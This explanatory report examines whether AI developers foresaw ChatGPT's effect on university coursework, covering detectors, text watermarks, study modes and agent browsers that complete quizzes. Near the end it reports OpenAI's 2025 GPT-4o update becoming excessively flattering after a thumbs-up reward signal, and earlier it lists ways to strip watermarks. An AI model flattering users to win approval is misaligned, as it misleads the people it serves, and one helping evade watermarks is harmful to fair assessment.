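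GPT-3 had been writing passable paragraphs since 2020, and by 2022 its successors were better. According to Schulman, standard benchmarks showed little difference in raw ability between ChatGPT and those earlier models. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the investment firm a16z in an interview that ChatGPT and the models on the API were "fundamentally the same technology", apart perhaps from a small difference in training, but that the public's reaction was totally different. A speaker on OpenAI's podcast recalled that the evaluation results looked like "the same thing" with an interface added, so users didn't have to prompt as much.

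ChatGPT's interface changed what a student had to do to get an essay. The original GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so a user got the best results by writing an opening that an essay would naturally follow, and revising it if the result was wrong. ChatGPT took instructions in plain English, and a student who didn't like the reply could ask for a shorter version with more about Serbia. Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT was better at inferring what people wanted, and that they could get it over several exchanges.

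Price probably explains less of ChatGPT's effect on universities than the interface does. Students could already generate text for free before ChatGPT, with GPT-J for example, and no wave of cheating followed. Free access may have been necessary, but it clearly wasn't sufficient. Publicity mattered too. Heaven points out that OpenAI had never pitched the earlier versions to the public.

Saying that the capability was the same is also slightly misleading, because benchmarks typically measure what a model can do when someone who understands it sets the task. For a first-year student, a model that writes a good essay from a one-line request is more capable than one that needs a carefully designed prompt, even if their benchmark scores are the same. Liam Fedus, another of the scientists who built ChatGPT, said the conversational training data turned out to have a big positive effect. OpenAI's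 staff were badly placed to notice how much this would matter to a beginner. Agarwal admitted that they worked on the models so much that they forgot how surprising outsiders could find them.

OpenAI chose ChatGPT's price and interface, but it did not know how people would respond. More than three months after the launch, when tens of millions of people were using the product, OpenAI's Jan Leike said he would love to understand what was driving its popularity and that the team didn't know. It seems unfair to expect the people with the best data to have predicted ChatGPT's success when they could not explain it afterwards.

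### Users find the uses

OpenAI originally intended ChatGPT's release to get feedback from researchers, not to serve students or the general public. By late 2022 it had already trained GPT-4 and planned to spend six months making it safer, and the feedback would help with that work. Murati told a16z that ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, an earlier project that looked up information and cited its sources. The week before the launch, the company worried that ChatGPT wasn't good enough. Murati described OpenAI's general strategy as making its tools available to many people, letting them experiment and seeing what happens.

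Developers have a good reason to work this way, because a chatbot accepts any request a person can type and nobody can list them all in advance. Some uses of ChatGPT did surprise OpenAI's team. Schulman, for instance, underestimated how much people would probe the chatbot's political views, and thought the company might have collected its training data differently if it had expected this.

OpenAI had already named essay-writing as a use in 2020, however, so it was not something only users could have discovered. Students added local knowledge. They knew how much a paper counted towards the grade, whether the lecturer only skimmed it, and whether anyone would ask about it afterwards. OpenAI had no practical way to learn this for thousands of courses. That made it harder to estimate how much cheating there would be, but OpenAI could still foresee some.

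### Institutions have hidden dependencies

University regulations typically set word limits, deadlines and penalties for plagiarism. They did not require that writing 2,000 words be hard work, because it always had been, but the essay's value as evidence depended on that effort. An institution can easily miss a dependency like this because it causes no trouble until the work becomes easy, and by then many of its practices rely on it.

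Universities arguably share responsibility for what happened, because their assessment was already weak. They already knew that students could use ghostwriters, yet many left online exams unsupervised. The Reading markers, who missed nearly all of GPT-4's scripts, probably couldn't have spotted a ghostwriter's work either. In the first row of the table above, where no one uses AI, about one good essay in ten still comes from a student who doesn't know the material. On this view, ChatGPT mostly exposed and enlarged a weakness that universities had already accepted.

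This argument is largely right about knowledge. Universities understood far better than OpenAI what a grade rested on, and only they could change an exam. The argument is less convincing about blame. While ghostwriting was slow and expensive, a university could reasonably accept the risk instead of paying for more exam halls. OpenAI helped to lower the price, which can make the same risk intolerable. After the launch, more of the blame shifts to the universities, since many of them kept setting unsupervised exams when everyone could see the weakness.

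Weak assessment is also a bad excuse for a developer's failure to foresee the effect. A tool that exploits a weaker system does more damage, and the damage is easier to predict. Somebody who runs exams could have explained the weakness to OpenAI in an hour.

### People and institutions react to one another

A student's decision to use AI can also depend on what other students do, which the table above leaves out. Suppose that a department always gives good marks to the best 62% of essays, which is the share of good essays when nobody uses AI. If half of the weaker students start to use it, 71% of the essays are good. There are now more good essays than good marks, and if the examiner can't tell the good ones apart, a capable student's chance of a good mark falls from 80% to 70% (0.80 × 62/71). If all of the weaker students use AI, it falls to 62%. This gives capable students a reason to use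 AI too. Departments that mark against fixed standards avoid this pressure, although their graduates still compete for the same jobs.

Universities also react, and students then react to the universities, for example by avoiding words that might lead to a false accusation or by choosing a course for its take-home exam. Each reaction changes the conditions for the next forecast.

Expecting something can also help bring it about. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe a loop that David Collingridge, a British historian of science, found in energy planning. Planners who expected demand to grow built extra supply as a precaution. Consumers responded by using more, so demand did grow, and the planners' forecast appeared to be correct. Something similar could happen at a university that expects all its students to use AI and therefore designs every assignment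 for students who do.

These reactions are very hard to predict, and they probably strongly influenced how far the disruption spread and how long it lasted. But the first wave of cheating required only students with deadlines and free accounts, so a developer could have foreseen it without predicting how universities would respond.

### Developers have little commercial reason to look

If a chatbot makes essays less reliable, most of the harm falls on universities and honest students, who can't make the developer compensate them. One of the developers whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed admitted that companies often study social impact only when doing so helps the business or a regulator insists. Murati's account suggests another reason. OpenAI had decided to build products because it didn't think it could develop AI in a laboratory without feedback from real users. For a company that thinks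 this way, a release is an easy way to find out what a system does, and many of the problems it reveals harm other people.

Competition can make this worse. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge thought that competition leads people to consider fewer options and weakens their ability to think critically, because rivals end up competing over who can pursue the same course fastest.

Money explains less about ChatGPT's launch than one might expect. The product was free and the team thought it would be minor, so OpenAI had no large profit to protect. There is no sign that anyone at the company predicted the damage to universities and concealed the prediction. OpenAI also sought forecasts about a race between developers, though these forecasts had no obvious commercial use. The lack of a financial incentive does help explain why nobody seems to have had the job of assessing how a popular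 chatbot would affect coursework. Murati said the company was so excited about GPT-4 that it had put ChatGPT "in the rearview mirror".

### Merton and Collingridge

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton asked, in "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", why people who act with a purpose so often fail to anticipate the results. Parvin and Pollock (2020), in *Unintended by Design*, group his answers under three headings. People may be ignorant, which includes not knowing what kind of knowledge they need. They may err, for example by assuming that what worked in the past will work in a new situation. Or they may want the immediate result so much that they don't consider any others, which Merton called "the imperious immediacy of interest".

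Ignorance, error and immediate interest all played a part at OpenAI in November 2022. Its staff did not know how popular ChatGPT would be. They also made an error of the kind Merton described, since Heaven reports that they thought ChatGPT only had to meet the standard they had set for earlier models, which few members of the public had used. Their immediate interest was GPT-4. Of the three causes, only ignorance is strictly a limit on knowledge. A more careful team could have avoided the error, and one with different priorities could have spent more time on side effects.

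In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know about them while they can still change the technology, and this is rarely the case. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

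Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted their effects on city air or the effects of adding lead to petrol. Testing one car would not have helped, because one car's exhaust doesn't harm a city, just as one essay written with ChatGPT doesn't harm a university. Decades later the effects were clear, but by then too much depended on the car. Collingridge called this entrenchment, by which he meant that technologies come to rely on one another, so changing one means changing many.

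ChatGPT fits the second half of the dilemma well, and its effects became hard to control unusually fast. On 29 November 2022, the day before its release, OpenAI could have altered or postponed the product almost without anyone noticing. Within five days of release it had a million users. By the time universities understood the problem, OpenAI could not have solved it alone, because the public knew what such models could do and other developers could supply them. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that control takes administrative capacity, legal authority and political support as well as technical skill. OpenAI had no control over exams. Coursework was also hard to replace by then, because universities had arranged their staffing, timetables and student numbers around it.

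The first half of Collingridge's dilemma, that people can't predict a new technology's effects well enough to act on them, fits ChatGPT less well. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that prediction comes in degrees. In 1990 nobody could have foreseen all the consequences of an electric car, but anybody could have forecast them much better than people in 1908 could have forecast those of the car. With many technologies, perhaps most, people can foresee some of the effects before it is too late to act. ChatGPT was much closer to the electric car, because people had already been using GPT-3 for two and a half years.

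Croy's own subject, computers in education, includes a case of partial foresight. In 1979 the philosopher Patrick Suppes wrote that by 2020, "or shortly thereafter", students should be able to hold the kind of dialogue with a computer tutor that Socrates thought desirable. He predicted both the product and the date well. But the passage Croy quotes is about teaching, and the same ability created a risk to assessment, because a computer that can discuss Plato with a student can also write the student's essay on Plato.

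Collingridge's remedy was to stop relying on prediction and make decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if a mistake does little harm and people can discover it and undo the harm quickly and cheaply. Universities noticed the problem with ChatGPT within weeks, but the harm was hard to undo. Croy replies that making decisions easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. OpenAI's launch supports Croy. The company could have made the release easier to correct by admitting users in stages, as it had with GPT-3. This needed no detailed forecast of the effects, only a sense of how large they might be. The team wrongly expected a minor launch, so it had little reason to accept the delay.

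Genus and Stirling raise a different problem: Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how to give those people real influence. This matters for ChatGPT because the people who set exams had the knowledge OpenAI lacked, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have thought of them as affected.

### Limits of knowledge and choices

The main objection to such explanations is that they can become excuses. Parvin and Pollock open their paper with a coffee shop conversation, a composite of several they have had. A man describes a plan for "smart" traffic control that would clear the road for ambulances. A woman worries about mass surveillance, hackers and the environmental cost of all the sensors, and asks what good it does to reach the hospital sooner if the patient then waits for hours. He replies that there are always unintended consequences, and treats the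 matter as closed.

Parvin and Pollock argue that this phrase confuses unanticipated consequences, which nobody foresaw, with unintended ones, which nobody wanted but people may have foreseen. They credit the policy analyst Frank de Zwart with tracing the confusion back to Merton. In their view, technology companies benefit from it because they can describe a foreseeable effect as unknowable when it was only outside their engineers' speciality. They also note that companies readily take credit for unplanned effects that turn out well.

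Much of this applies to ChatGPT. Nobody at OpenAI intended to help students cheat, but the company had listed the possibility in print. Murati presented the good new uses people found for ChatGPT as a result of making the technology accessible, and bad uses arise the same way. Leike told Heaven that OpenAI should still act in advance on the safety problems it does anticipate, so he did not use the difficulty of foresight as a general excuse.

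But this objection can go too far. A composite conversation can illustrate an excuse, but it isn't evidence of how often companies use it. Nor is an effect foreseeable in any useful sense just because a critic can name it. The woman in the coffee shop raises about half a dozen problems in a minute, and a developer that had to resolve every harm anyone could name would release very little. A more reasonable test is whether the developer could have learned what it needed with modest effort, using methods that existed then. If so, failing to find out was a choice. The table applies this test to the seven causes.

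| Cause | Limit or choice? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is not in the output | Mostly a choice | Lecturers could have marked some of ChatGPT's essays |
| The number of users | Mostly a limit | The best precedent suggested about 100,000 in the first week |
| Price and interface | Both | OpenAI chose them but couldn't tell how the public would respond |
| Users find the uses | A limit in general, but not for essays | OpenAI had named this use in 2020 |
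| Hidden dependencies | Mostly a choice | People who run exams could have explained them |
| Reactions | Mostly a limit | Nobody had a reliable way to predict them |
| Little commercial reason to look | A choice | OpenAI sought other forecasts that had no obvious commercial use |

The limits mostly concern how large the effect would be, while the choices mostly concern whether it could happen and what anyone might do about it. This matches the warnings from before the launch, which were far more accurate about whether the effect could happen than about how large it would be.

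The last row is the most open to dispute. A company that spends heavily on other people's problems may fall behind rivals that don't, so the word "choice" can overstate the company's freedom. This is a serious defence for avoiding a six-month delay, but a weak one for avoiding a precaution that would take a few lecturers a day.

Responsibility for overlooking the hidden dependency is more evenly divided. OpenAI could have asked an exam board what its essays were worth as evidence, and the board could have considered how that would change if writing one took no effort. Both had access to GPT-3 for more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and neither needed to know the launch date to ask these questions.

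## What did developers do once the disruption was visible?

Two months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI released a program to identify AI-written essays, but later withdrew it because it was too inaccurate. The company also had a much more accurate tool, a watermark, which it held back until 2026, when a European law required AI companies to mark generated text. In the meantime, developers launched some products meant to help students learn and others that made it easier to avoid learning.

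This record is a test of OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment, releasing systems in steps and learning from real use. Under this policy, foreseeing an effect matters less if the company responds well once it appears.

### The detector

On 31 January 2023, OpenAI released an AI-text detector, a program that estimates from a text alone whether a machine wrote it. Fortune (2023) presented it as an attempt to curb ChatGPT's reputation as a "freewheeling cheating machine".

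OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) explains how the company trained its detector, a language model, on pairs of texts about the same topic, one written by a person and one by a machine. The machine-written texts came from several organisations' models, so the detector could in principle also catch essays written with ChatGPT's rivals. Four people wrote the post, including Aaronson and Kirchner, who had worked on the watermark before ChatGPT's launch.

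On a "challenge set" of English texts, the detector flagged 26% of those written by AI and wrongly flagged 9% of those written by people. If a university had used it on 1,000 essays, 200 of them AI-written, it would have flagged 52 of those 200 and 72 of the 800 written by people. Only 42% of the flagged essays (52 of 124) would have been AI-written. The lack of a flag would have been even less informative, since 17% of the unflagged essays (148 of 876) would have been AI-written, compared with 20% of all the essays.

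With these error rates, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if AI wrote more than about 26% of the essays. If AI wrote 10% of them, the university would get 26 correct flags and 81 false ones for every 1,000 essays. That 10% is close to the share of British students who have since admitted putting AI text directly into assessed work.

The detector may have done better on ordinary coursework, since a challenge set is presumably harder than average. But OpenAI warned that it was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, that it did much worse in languages other than English and that students could edit their text to evade it. The company said nobody should use the result as the main basis for a decision. A careful lecturer could still have talked to students whose work it flagged, but more than half of those students would have done nothing wrong.

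OpenAI said it was releasing the detector to find out whether imperfect tools like this were useful. It also published a preliminary guide for teachers and a feedback form, and said it was talking to American educators about what they were seeing in their classrooms. This kind of consultation could have helped before ChatGPT's launch. Two months after the launch, it could still help OpenAI understand the problem, but teachers were already dealing with it.

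On 20 July 2023 OpenAI withdrew the detector because of its "low rate of accuracy". It announced this in an update to the original post, with little publicity, according to Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns*. OpenAI already knew the error rates when it released the detector six months earlier, because it published them that day. At the end of August, it published advice for teachers that said AI detectors didn't work reliably. This was useful, especially to universities that were considering buying a detector from another company.

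### The watermark OpenAI held back

A detector can only estimate from style whether a person or a machine wrote a text, and their styles largely overlap. The watermark that Aaronson had described before ChatGPT's launch makes this estimate unnecessary, because the model leaves a pattern in its word choices that anyone with the secret key can check.

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had debated its watermark internally for roughly two years and that the tool had been ready for about a year. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," one person told the newspaper, in a passage that OODA Loop reproduced. The tool was 99.9% accurate, according to BGR's account of the report.

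A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many errors are missed essays and how many are false accusations. If both error rates were 0.1%, the watermark would catch nearly all of the 200 AI-written essays in the example and wrongly flag about one of the other 800. It would catch the AI-written essays only if the students had used ChatGPT and handed in enough of its text unaltered.

An OpenAI survey in April 2023 found that people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one, according to the Journal's report, as quoted by Willison (2024). But 69% of ChatGPT users believed that cheating-detection technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. Survey answers are a poor guide to how many would actually do so, but the figure would worry any company trying to grow.

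OpenAI gave its reasons in an update to OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), without mentioning the loss of users:

- Images and audio were a higher priority because people widely considered them riskier.
- The watermark was easy to defeat. It survived some paraphrasing, but a user could translate the text, have another model reword it, or ask ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words and then delete the characters.
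- It could harm some groups more than others, for example by stigmatising people who use AI to help them write in English as a second language.
- Even a low false-positive rate would produce many false positives in total if people checked enormous amounts of text.

OpenAI seems to have genuinely given priority to images and audio. In March 2024, it contributed a case study on tracing the origin of images to Partnership on AI's *Synthetic Media Framework*. This priority is defensible for society as a whole, but it does not help universities.

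Ease of evasion is a fairly weak reason to withhold a watermark. When a student evades one, the university misses an essay it would very likely have missed anyway, since markers at Reading queried only 6% of GPT-4's scripts. Those scripts were almost unedited, and a watermark would probably have caught most of the longer ones. It would also have made cheating take more effort, and low effort was a large part of ChatGPT's appeal to cheats.

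The concern about second-language writers is more serious. A watermark can correctly show that a student used ChatGPT without showing that the student broke a rule. If students who write in a second language use ChatGPT more often to polish their own work, they will attract more suspicion even when the watermark detector makes no mistakes. Universities could reduce this harm by deciding what help to allow before they check any essays, but many hadn't done so in 2023.

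Checking more essays does increase the total number of false positives, which matters to every student wrongly accused. But it also catches proportionally more AI-written essays, so it doesn't make any single flag less trustworthy.

Willison gives a simpler explanation. He writes that watermarking might make sense if ChatGPT were the only tool of its kind, but a determined cheat can switch to a rival without a watermark. So a company that is the only one to add a watermark loses customers and prevents little cheating. This argument was strong by August 2024 but weaker in early 2023, when ChatGPT had far less competition, so the watermark probably lost much of its value to universities while OpenAI debated it.

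### Products for teaching and study

In May 2024 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Edu, a version for universities that gave administrators controls and, by default, didn't use conversations to train models. OpenAI said it built the product because of the experience of Oxford, Columbia, Arizona State and other universities that were already using its business version. So OpenAI could learn from universities before launching a product. But these universities were customers looking for good ways to use ChatGPT, and privacy and administrator controls don't make an essay more reliable evidence of what a student has learned.

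ChatGPT Edu gave OpenAI a direct relationship with institutions. In February 2025, California State University announced that it would offer the product to more than 460,000 students. Two months later, OpenAI made its paid ChatGPT Plus subscription free to college students in the United States and Canada until the end of May. The offer covered most of the final-exam season, when students could use a better model to revise or to finish overdue coursework.

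Developers then began to change how their chatbots answered students. Anthropic introduced a learning mode for Claude in April 2025, OpenAI launched study mode in July and Google added Guided Learning to Gemini in August. These modes lead a student through a problem with questions and hints instead of solving it. OpenAI wrote the instructions for study mode with teachers, scientists and education specialists. It is not known to have consulted the people affected nearly as closely before it launched ChatGPT.

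The evidence available in 2025 supported the basic design. In the Turkish trial by Bastani and colleagues, the version that gave hints avoided the harm that the ordinary chatbot did. But the large gains students made while practising with the hint version disappeared in the exam, so a developer that measured only how well students did while using its tool would have greatly overestimated how much they learned.

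Google DeepMind and the tutoring company Eedi published a more encouraging trial in November 2025. It involved 165 pupils at five British secondary schools who received maths help by text chat. Some got it from human tutors alone, and others from LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, with a human tutor checking every message. The tutors sent about 76% of the model's messages with little or no change. Pupils helped by the supervised model then solved 66% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 61% of those helped only by people. The trial was small, one of its organisers made the model, and tutors checked its messages, so it is weak evidence about students using AI on their own.

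The main weakness of study mode is that students can switch it off. In the Turkish trial, the researchers decided which version each student got, but a ChatGPT user who becomes impatient with hints can return to the ordinary chatbot and ask for the answer. The students most likely to do this are probably the ones who would have learned most from the hints. Study mode is therefore valuable for people who already want to learn, but it does little to protect the validity of coursework marks.

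Developers also paid for teacher training. In July 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed $23 million to an academy run with the American Federation of Teachers, a large union. The academy aimed to train 400,000 teachers over five years, which works out at less than $60 per teacher. The programme was mainly for schools, and training cannot enable lecturers to check who wrote a take-home essay.

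### Browsers that do the coursework

Several launches in the same year were a good test of whether developers had learned to consider education beforehand. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can operate websites for a user, and the AI search company Perplexity released Comet, a browser with similar abilities. OpenAI's own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, followed in October. A student using the original ChatGPT had to copy questions out of a course website and paste the answers back in, but an agent could open the site, read the material, take the quiz and submit it.

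This threatened some coursework, such as weekly quizzes and discussion board posts, that universities had kept because it seemed safer than essays. A teacher who required students to work through a course step by step could no longer assume that a person had completed each step.

Perplexity began offering Comet free to students in September. When a user posted a video of the browser completing an online course assignment, Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, replied, "Absolutely don't do this." He clearly understood the problem, but a reply on social media is a weak safeguard for a product the company was giving to students.

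Google went further that September by testing a "homework help" button in its Chrome browser that appeared on course websites. One click could send the question on the screen to Google's AI and bring back an answer. Instructors complained that the button showed up even during quizzes, and Google paused it within weeks. Almost any lecturer could have predicted this complaint, but Google doesn't appear to have asked the affected universities beforehand.

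It is hard to call the button a failure of foresight, because nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch, Google knew that students used AI to cheat, that very large numbers of them used Chrome, and that the button would appear next to graded work. Google also had an obvious remedy, which was to leave the button off course websites. But the mistake was easy to correct, because Google could remove the button without changing the rest of Chrome.

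Cheating with general-purpose agents is harder to prevent. A developer could make its agent refuse to submit quizzes on the best-known course platforms, but the agent would need to recognise which tasks a teacher had forbidden, because a lecturer might legitimately use it to test a new quiz and a disabled student might need it to operate the website. But even an imperfect refusal would stop some casual cheating, and developers could have worked out the exceptions with universities before launching.

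### The watermark becomes law

The European Union eventually removed part of the commercial obstacle to watermarks by requiring every provider in its market to use them. Under Article 50(2) of its AI Act, providers must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-detectable form. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) explains that the rule took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The European Commission published its transparency guidelines only on 20 July (DLA Piper, 2026).

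Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft agreed to a code of practice on how to comply, Information Age reports. In August, Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced that future Claude models would watermark their text worldwide, because the company had no lasting way to limit the mark to one region. The watermark uses a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method in the same family as Aaronson's 2022 proposal. Google had compared user ratings of Gemini's answers with and without a watermark and found no significant difference, which suggests that a watermark need not make writing worse.

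OpenAI followed on 5 October with a watermarking method called textGrain. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI planned to add it by default to eligible ChatGPT text in the EU within weeks. Companies that use OpenAI's models through its API can switch it on anywhere, but ChatGPT users outside the EU don't get it by default, so an essay that ChatGPT writes for a student in Britain or the United States will normally have no watermark.

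The method's first author, Xiang Li, explained it to China Science Daily with a simplified example. Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of all possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Any one key therefore makes one of the words more likely, but across all keys the two remain equally likely.

In some earlier schemes, the key fully determined each word, so a user who asked the same question twice could get less varied answers. textGrain limits how much randomness, measured as entropy, the key removes. In Li's example, the key changes an even choice between two words, which has 1 bit of entropy, to a 70–30 choice, which has about 0.88 bits. It therefore removes about 0.12 bits, rather than the full bit it would remove if it determined the word.

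OpenAI tested the method with a target of wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked texts. On psychology passages, the method detected the mark in about 80% of those with 200 tokens (around 150 words) and 95% of those with 400. It did much worse on mathematics, where there are fewer ways to say the same thing. In a test on 400-token texts, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms lowered the detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% lowered it to 17%.

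The fall is steep because the preferred word depends on the words before it as well as the key. Suppose it depends on the previous four words. A word then keeps its mark only if the student changes neither it nor any of those four. Changing 10% of the words at random leaves 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the marks intact, and changing 25% leaves 0.75⁵, or 24%.

The next table applies these rates to the earlier example of 1,000 essays. It assumes that all 200 AI-written texts came from a watermarked OpenAI model and that each text is 400 tokens long. Most essays are longer, which should make the watermark easier to find.

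| Tool | AI texts flagged, of 200 | Human texts flagged, of 800 | Chance that a flagged text is AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 detector | 52 | 72 | 42% |
| textGrain, text unedited | 184 | 8 | 96% |
| textGrain, 10% of words replaced | 132 | 8 | 94% |
| textGrain, 25% of words replaced | 34 | 8 | 81% |

Even after heavy editing, a flag from textGrain would be much better evidence than a flag from the old detector. Editing mostly lets more AI-written texts go undetected. A university could accept that if it also supervised some of its assessment, but eight false flags in 800 would still be too many to justify punishing students on a flag alone.

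Universities generally can't use textGrain. OpenAI lets only approved researchers and expert organisations check text for the watermark, and it decides on applications case by case. It has kept the tool off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". Anyone can use its verification tool for images and audio, described in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). More caution about text is reasonable, since the images carry signed data as well as a watermark, and few lecturers know how to interpret a false-positive rate. But OpenAI released a far worse text detector to everyone in 2023, and it could give trained university staff access to the new one without opening it to the public.

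A European Commission (2026) study judged marking techniques partly by how easily people could check a mark and whether one detector could work for every provider. Those two criteria matter most to a university, and current arrangements do badly on both. Each company has its own key, so a university would have to check an essay with every provider, and finding no mark still wouldn't prove that a person wrote it. Anthropic said in August that it would "soon" let other companies' software check for Claude's mark.

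When the grace period ended on 2 December, the Hungarian news site Index published *Életbe lépett az új uniós szabályozás, vége az AI-jal való trükközéseknek* (Gábor, 2026), which announced the end of trickery with AI and asked whether students should be afraid. They have little reason to be for now. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Aaronson was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

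Even with better access, universities would still have to decide what a watermark means. Anthropic's watermark shows that Claude was probably involved in a text, but it can't distinguish an essay that Claude wrote from one that it heavily edited. If a university allows heavy editing but forbids essays written by Claude, an examiner who finds the watermark will still have to ask the student how they used Claude.

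## Have developers foreseen other social effects any better?

Developers have often named social effects in advance, and sometimes acted on their own warnings, but they have rarely known how large the effects would be. OpenAI delayed a model in 2019 for fear of misinformation, but studies of the 2024 elections found much less harm than people expected. In 2024 OpenAI warned that people might come to rely on chatbots emotionally, then released an update without testing for that risk. Its researchers estimated which jobs AI could affect, but not when this would happen or whether people would lose those jobs. Anthropic held back a chatbot in 2022 to avoid starting a race between developers, but a race began anyway.

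### Misinformation

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, the model before GPT-3, but released only a much smaller version because it was worried about "malicious applications" (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then other developers had released bigger models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give other developers a complete example of a staged release, according to its post *GPT-2 1.5B release*.

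*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI learned while it delayed the full release of GPT-2. The company had feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abusive posts. It monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and gave outside research groups access to the model.

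GPT-2 turned out to be capable of writing believable fake news. Researchers at Cornell University picked the most readable fake news stories from several versions of the model and showed them to the public. People rated stories from the two largest versions about as credible as real New York Times articles. Those who noticed mistakes often explained them away.

But OpenAI found no direct misuse. It did find people discussing misuse on public forums, though that discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the announcement, so OpenAI's warning probably caused some of the interest that it then monitored. They acknowledged that they could not see what governments and sophisticated criminals were doing.

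Some of their other predictions have held up well. They expected machine-written text to become harder to detect as models grew, and OpenAI's 2023 detector did fail. They also warned that an easy-to-use interface could let unskilled people misuse a model, and called this "a substantial threat but hard to predict exactly when". Before the academic warnings of 2020, they suggested in passing that platforms might need to track data such as how long a text took to write, to detect the use of language models "in the education system".

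By 2024 many people outside OpenAI shared its fear of misinformation. In January the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk. Sixteen US states passed laws on AI in elections, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, and many required disclaimers on AI-generated media.

*AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024) found that AI disinformation campaigns were rarer and had less impact than most people had expected. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* examined every use of AI that a WIRED project had recorded in elections around the world that year, and found that half were not deceptive. Carr and Köhler give examples from Pakistan, Indonesia and India, where campaigns used AI to produce messages in languages that the candidates did not speak, or from candidates who were in jail.

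The Knight researchers also estimated that the deceptive content would have been cheap to produce without AI. This helps explain why language models disrupted coursework more than elections. Suppose a propagandist spends $1,000 on writing false stories and $99,000 on getting people to read them. A free writing tool cuts the total by 1%. A student needs only one reader, whom the university already pays, so the same tool removes nearly all of the student's work.

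The election studies are an imperfect test of OpenAI's fear. GPT-2 wrote text, but much of the concern in 2024 was about fake audio and video. The WIRED project could record only uses that somebody had noticed, and a machine-written post is easier to miss than a fake video of a president. The studies also don't cover spam or impersonation by email, and models have improved a lot since 2024. Still, OpenAI's worry about fake news was at least five years early, and probably too strong.

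OpenAI did have a remedy, which was to delay the full release of GPT-2. Little misuse followed that release, which could mean that the delay worked or that it was unnecessary. The second explanation seems more likely, since students at two universities copied GPT-2 during the delay and one group published its version.

### Emotional reliance

OpenAI warned about emotional reliance but did much less about it. In the *GPT-4o System Card* of August 2024, the company reported that some testers had spoken to the model as if they were forming a bond with it, using phrases such as "This is our last day together." These cases seemed harmless, but OpenAI wanted to know what would happen over longer periods. It suggested that a chatbot could comfort lonely people and reduce their need for human company, and that a model that remembered personal details could make people dependent on it.

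The description was good, but OpenAI did not estimate how many people would be affected or how badly. It planned to study the matter further.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering and more likely to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how this happened.

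To train a chat model to favour some replies over others, OpenAI scores each reply on several signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so this signal could reward flattery. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

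The company then put the model through its usual checks:

- Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally gave good results.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before a launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported flattery.

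OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its launch process either. Managers therefore had to choose between good metrics and the unease of a few experts. They launched because users had liked the model, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

The user trial was poorly suited to finding this problem. People tend to enjoy flattery, so the fault can look like an improvement in a test of whether users like a model. A small trial is also likely to miss rare harm. If a flattering chatbot seriously harmed one user in 100,000 each week, a trial with 50,000 users would probably include no such person. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, and the same rate would harm 5,000 of them.

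Flattery is a fault in a model's answers, so the update doesn't by itself show that many people had come to depend on ChatGPT. But OpenAI admitted that people were using it for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work. Most of the safety tests that could block a launch were about malicious users, rather than, for example, lonely people who ask a chatbot for reassurance and may be delighted with the answer.

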